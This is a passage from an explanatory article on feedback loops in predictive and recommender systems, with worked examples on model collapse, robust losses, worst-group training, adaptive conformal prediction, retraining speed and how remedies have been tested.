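| Favours items that might be popular (Thompson sampling) | Drift continues | Drift stops |
| Knows the user's interests and always picks the top items | Drift continues | Drift continues |

"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" concludes that the best protection is constant exploration and a supply of items that grows at least linearly. A video site with millions of uploads might manage this, but a lender or a school has only a few possible decisions and can't keep adding more.

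#### Who bears the cost

On a video site, exploration wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time on a dull clip. Random decisions elsewhere can do much more harm, often to people who gain nothing from the better predictor. Suppose a lender gives £5,000 loans to 100 applicants it would normally reject, and 30 default. If it recovers half of what it lent to those 30, it loses £75,000. The 30 borrowers have debts they can't repay and a default on their records, while the benefit of the data goes mainly to the lender and future applicants.

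In policing, random patrols take officers away from places where victims may need them and subject other residents to stops and searches that the forecast wouldn't have prompted. In schools, withholding help at random from high-risk students could keep some of them from graduating.

Organisations can reduce the harm by randomising only where the choice would otherwise be arbitrary. If a school has 50 places on a support programme and 80 students with nearly the same predicted risk, a lottery helps as many students as a ranking would. But it shows the programme's effect only for students near the cut-off. Those with very high or very low predicted risk still have no comparison group, so the weights fail for them as before.

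### Training data copied from a model

When a model's own outputs enter its training data, the most direct remedy is to keep enough data that people produced independently of the model. This also limits model collapse. If people label 1,000 new examples per round and the model labels 4,000, Taori and Hashimoto's proven upper bound on the bias is five times the error from one round of training. To reduce that multiple to two, developers could pay people to label another 3,000 examples every round.

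They could get the same multiple by removing 3,000 of the model's labels, if they could identify them. Removing 90% of them would reduce the multiple to 1.4. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began to watermark their translation system's output because they worried that the system would learn from its own translations on the web. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a program can detect. It identifies only text from systems that add it, and editing may destroy it. It also can't identify what people write themselves after learning from a model.

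A recommender's developers can log whether the site suggested each video, in which position and with what probability. They can then separate the views that the site prompted from those that users sought out, and use the logged probabilities for inverse weighting.

Developers can also have a model match the frequencies in its training data instead of always giving the most likely answer. As in the example of doctors and nurses, this keeps the majority label from spreading but reduces accuracy somewhat. Taori and Hashimoto also compared the two approaches on toxic language. A classifier labelled 23% of the human text toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's output. After 13 rounds, the gap had not grown when the program drew words at random from the likely candidates, with the figure still at 14.5%. When the program searched for the most probable text, the figure fell to 11.5%.

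Training on less data to save money can weaken these protections. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each new image classifier on a random sample of the accumulated data, no larger than the original dataset, bias grew more than when they used all of it.

### Outliers in training data

Outliers can pull a predictor's forecasts away from what most people do. A robust loss limits this by penalising large errors less than the squared error does. The Huber loss, a common choice, is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold. For the ten viewers in the first section, nine of whom watched for 2 seconds and one for 60, minimising the squared error gives a forecast of 7.8 seconds. The Huber loss with a threshold of 5 seconds gives 2.6. If a logging fault recorded the 60 seconds as 600, the squared-error forecast would rise to 61.8 seconds, while the Huber forecast would stay the same.

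Trimming deletes the most extreme records. This works well against faulty data, but it also removes the first signs of a new pattern. If 1% of shoppers start to buy in a completely new way, their number doubles every week, and the developers delete the most unusual 5% of records, the training data will contain none of the new behaviour for three weeks. In the fourth week, 8% of shoppers have adopted it, but they make up only about 3% of the remaining records. Developers can reduce this risk by storing the deleted records and checking whether they become more alike over time, since faulty records usually don't.

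#### Training for the worst-off group

If the outliers are atypical people whom the predictor should serve, developers may want to give them more weight. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed minimising an upper limit on the average loss of any group above a chosen size. The method gives more weight to cases with large losses, so developers don't need to know who belongs to which group.

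Suppose 90% of viewers watch a type of clip for 10 seconds and 10% watch for 30, and the predictor can't tell the two groups apart.

| Training goal | Forecast | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 12 seconds | 4 | 324 | 36 |
| Lowest error for the worse-off group | 20 seconds | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second predictor reduces the minority's error by more than two thirds but almost triples the average error. It may still be the better choice if people leave when their predictions are poor. With the first predictor, if the minority's share fell to 5%, the forecast would move to 11 seconds and the minority's error would rise to 361, which could drive more of them away. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that ordinary training can amplify disparities in this way. In a test with a program that suggested the next words as people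 typed, their method made minority users more satisfied.

Worst-group training gives more weight to records with large losses, while robust losses give them less. Faulty logs also produce large losses, so a predictor trained for the worst-off group may learn the faults. Before choosing between the two methods, developers need to find out whether their outliers reflect real behaviour or logging errors. Neither method helps with rare events that are absent from the data.

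### Prediction intervals that adapt

A predictor can also express uncertainty by forecasting a range. Conformal prediction sets the width of this range from the predictor's errors on past cases it wasn't trained on. If 90% of those errors were at most 40 orders, a grocery company that forecasts 500 orders for tomorrow would give a range of 460 to 540. Ranges set this way should contain about 90% of outcomes as long as future cases resemble past ones.

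Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every outcome. Let α be the share of outcomes that the company is willing to miss and α_t the setting for day t. The method calculates

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

where e_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. Suppose α and α_t are both 0.10 and γ is 0.02. If 600 orders arrive, the forecast has missed, and the new setting is 0.10 + 0.02 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.082. The next range must cover 91.8% of past errors instead of 90%, so it is wider. If 520 orders had arrived, the setting would have risen to 0.102 and the range would have become slightly narrower.

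Each miss moves the setting nine times as far as a correct range moves it in the other direction, which keeps the long-run share of misses near 10%. With these settings, the share can differ from 10% by at most 46/T after T outcomes, or 4.6 percentage points after 1,000. This holds however people's behaviour changes, even if the forecasts cause the change.

However, the guarantee only holds on average over time. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that such methods don't ensure safety at each moment. For example, a range could contain the outcome on every ordinary day but miss it on the first day of every emergency. A larger γ makes the method react faster, but it also makes the range's width fluctuate more. The method also needs outcomes promptly, so it is of little use for five-year loans.

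After six misses in a row, α_t in the example falls below zero, and the range becomes infinitely wide. This range accurately reflects how little the company knows, but the company can't use it to decide how many drivers to hire.

#### Handing cases to a person

When the range is too wide to be useful, the system can pass the decision to a person. The person's decisions can also serve as training data for the cases that are hardest to predict, much as the expert's answers do in DAgger. But people make mistakes too, and they may agree with the forecast because they saw it first.

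The workload is hardest to manage when conditions change suddenly. A lender with 10,000 applications a month might pass 5% of them to staff. At 20 minutes each, that is 167 hours of work a month, roughly one full-time job. If a crisis made the predictor uncertain about half of all applications, the lender would need about ten times as many staff.

#### When a robot's actions change how people walk

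A robot moving through a crowd can use prediction intervals to keep a safe distance from pedestrians. But pedestrians also react to the robot. If it leaves more space, they may walk straight through the gap instead of going round, and the prediction errors used to set the width of the interval no longer apply.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because new intervals change the robot's plan and the new plan changes the behaviour the intervals have to cover. Its method alternates between updating the plan and updating the intervals, and makes the intervals wide enough to allow for a limited change in behaviour. For example, if pedestrians' reactions change the probability of any event by at most five percentage points, an interval designed to cover 95% of the old behaviour will cover at least 90% of the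 new. The paper also gives conditions under which the process converges, using the same kind of contraction argument as the theory of retraining.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would react to the robot's latest plan, recalculates the prediction intervals from those reactions, and plans again. This avoids collecting an impractical amount of data from real encounters, but the accuracy of the intervals depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrates repeatedly and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than those of other conformal methods. Those tests were simulations with two or three agents, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a crowded pavement.

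### How fast to retrain

Frequent retraining on recent data helps a predictor follow outside change, but it can also speed up a feedback loop. Suppose each new forecast gives a weight of w to the latest outcomes and 1 − w to the previous forecast, which summarises older data. If s is the watch time without feedback, then

f_(t+1) = (1 − w) · f_t + w · (s + b · f_t)

Each round multiplies an existing error by 1 − w(1 − b). The table compares two situations after ten rounds. In the first, viewers' watch time rises by 10 seconds for outside reasons and there is no feedback. In the second, the forecast starts with an error of one second and b is 1.2.

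| Weight of the latest data | Outside change not yet followed | Error under strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| 50% | 0.01 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 20% | 1.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 10% | 3.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

Including older data in retraining only delays a self-fulfilling loop. If b is above 1, the error still grows without limit, and if b is between 0 and 1, the predictor reaches the same stable point later. When predictions are strongly self-defeating, including older data can stop the loop. If b is −1.5, retraining only on the latest data makes every error 1.5 times as large and reverses its sign. Giving equal weight to the latest data and the previous forecast instead shrinks the error to a quarter of its size each round.

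Developers can do more to weaken a self-fulfilling loop by permanently keeping some records from before deployment in the training data. If these make up a quarter of the data, a feedback strength of 1.2 falls to 0.9, and errors no longer grow without limit. But the predictor stays partly fitted to how people used to behave. Hardt's penalty on large forecasts can also stabilise retraining, but it puts the forecasts on the wrong scale.

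Lee and Zrnic simulated credit scoring with data on 30,000 people, in which some applicants changed their details to improve their scores and others didn't react. When the applicants who didn't react changed at random every round, ordinary retraining performed better the faster their share declined. When they stayed the same, it did better the larger their share was. Data that the predictor didn't influence therefore helped only if they were steady. The main experiments didn't compare recent training data with older data, so they support only part of the argument for keeping old records.

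Developers can also collect more data before each deployment. Lee and Zrnic prove a better guarantee for this than for deploying after every record, but they don't know whether the difference is real or comes only from a weakness in their proof.

Recent records from randomly chosen decisions avoid much of the conflict, because they reflect outside change without repeating the predictor's choices. But they are usually scarce, and they still show any lasting effect earlier predictions had on people.

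### Testing remedies over repeated rounds

A remedy that works at first may fail after the predictor has been retrained several times. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* cites simulations in which this happened. The review therefore focuses on studies that tested a remedy with repeated model updates or with live users. It includes 24 studies from 347 search results, many of which were irrelevant, and 22 of the 24 concern recommenders.

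| Type of test | All 24 studies | The 22 on recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 14 | 12 |
| Live users only | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

So only ten studies tested a remedy on real people. The review covered a limited set of databases and probably missed some work, but a separate survey it cites found the same shortage. In that survey, 115 of 127 studies of popularity bias (the tendency to recommend items that are already popular) used fixed data without updating the model.

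The tests also often measured the wrong thing. Thirteen of the 24 studies reported only performance, such as clicks or accuracy, and this was especially common in tests with live users. A self-fulfilling loop can raise both, so a remedy that weakened the loop might look like a failure.
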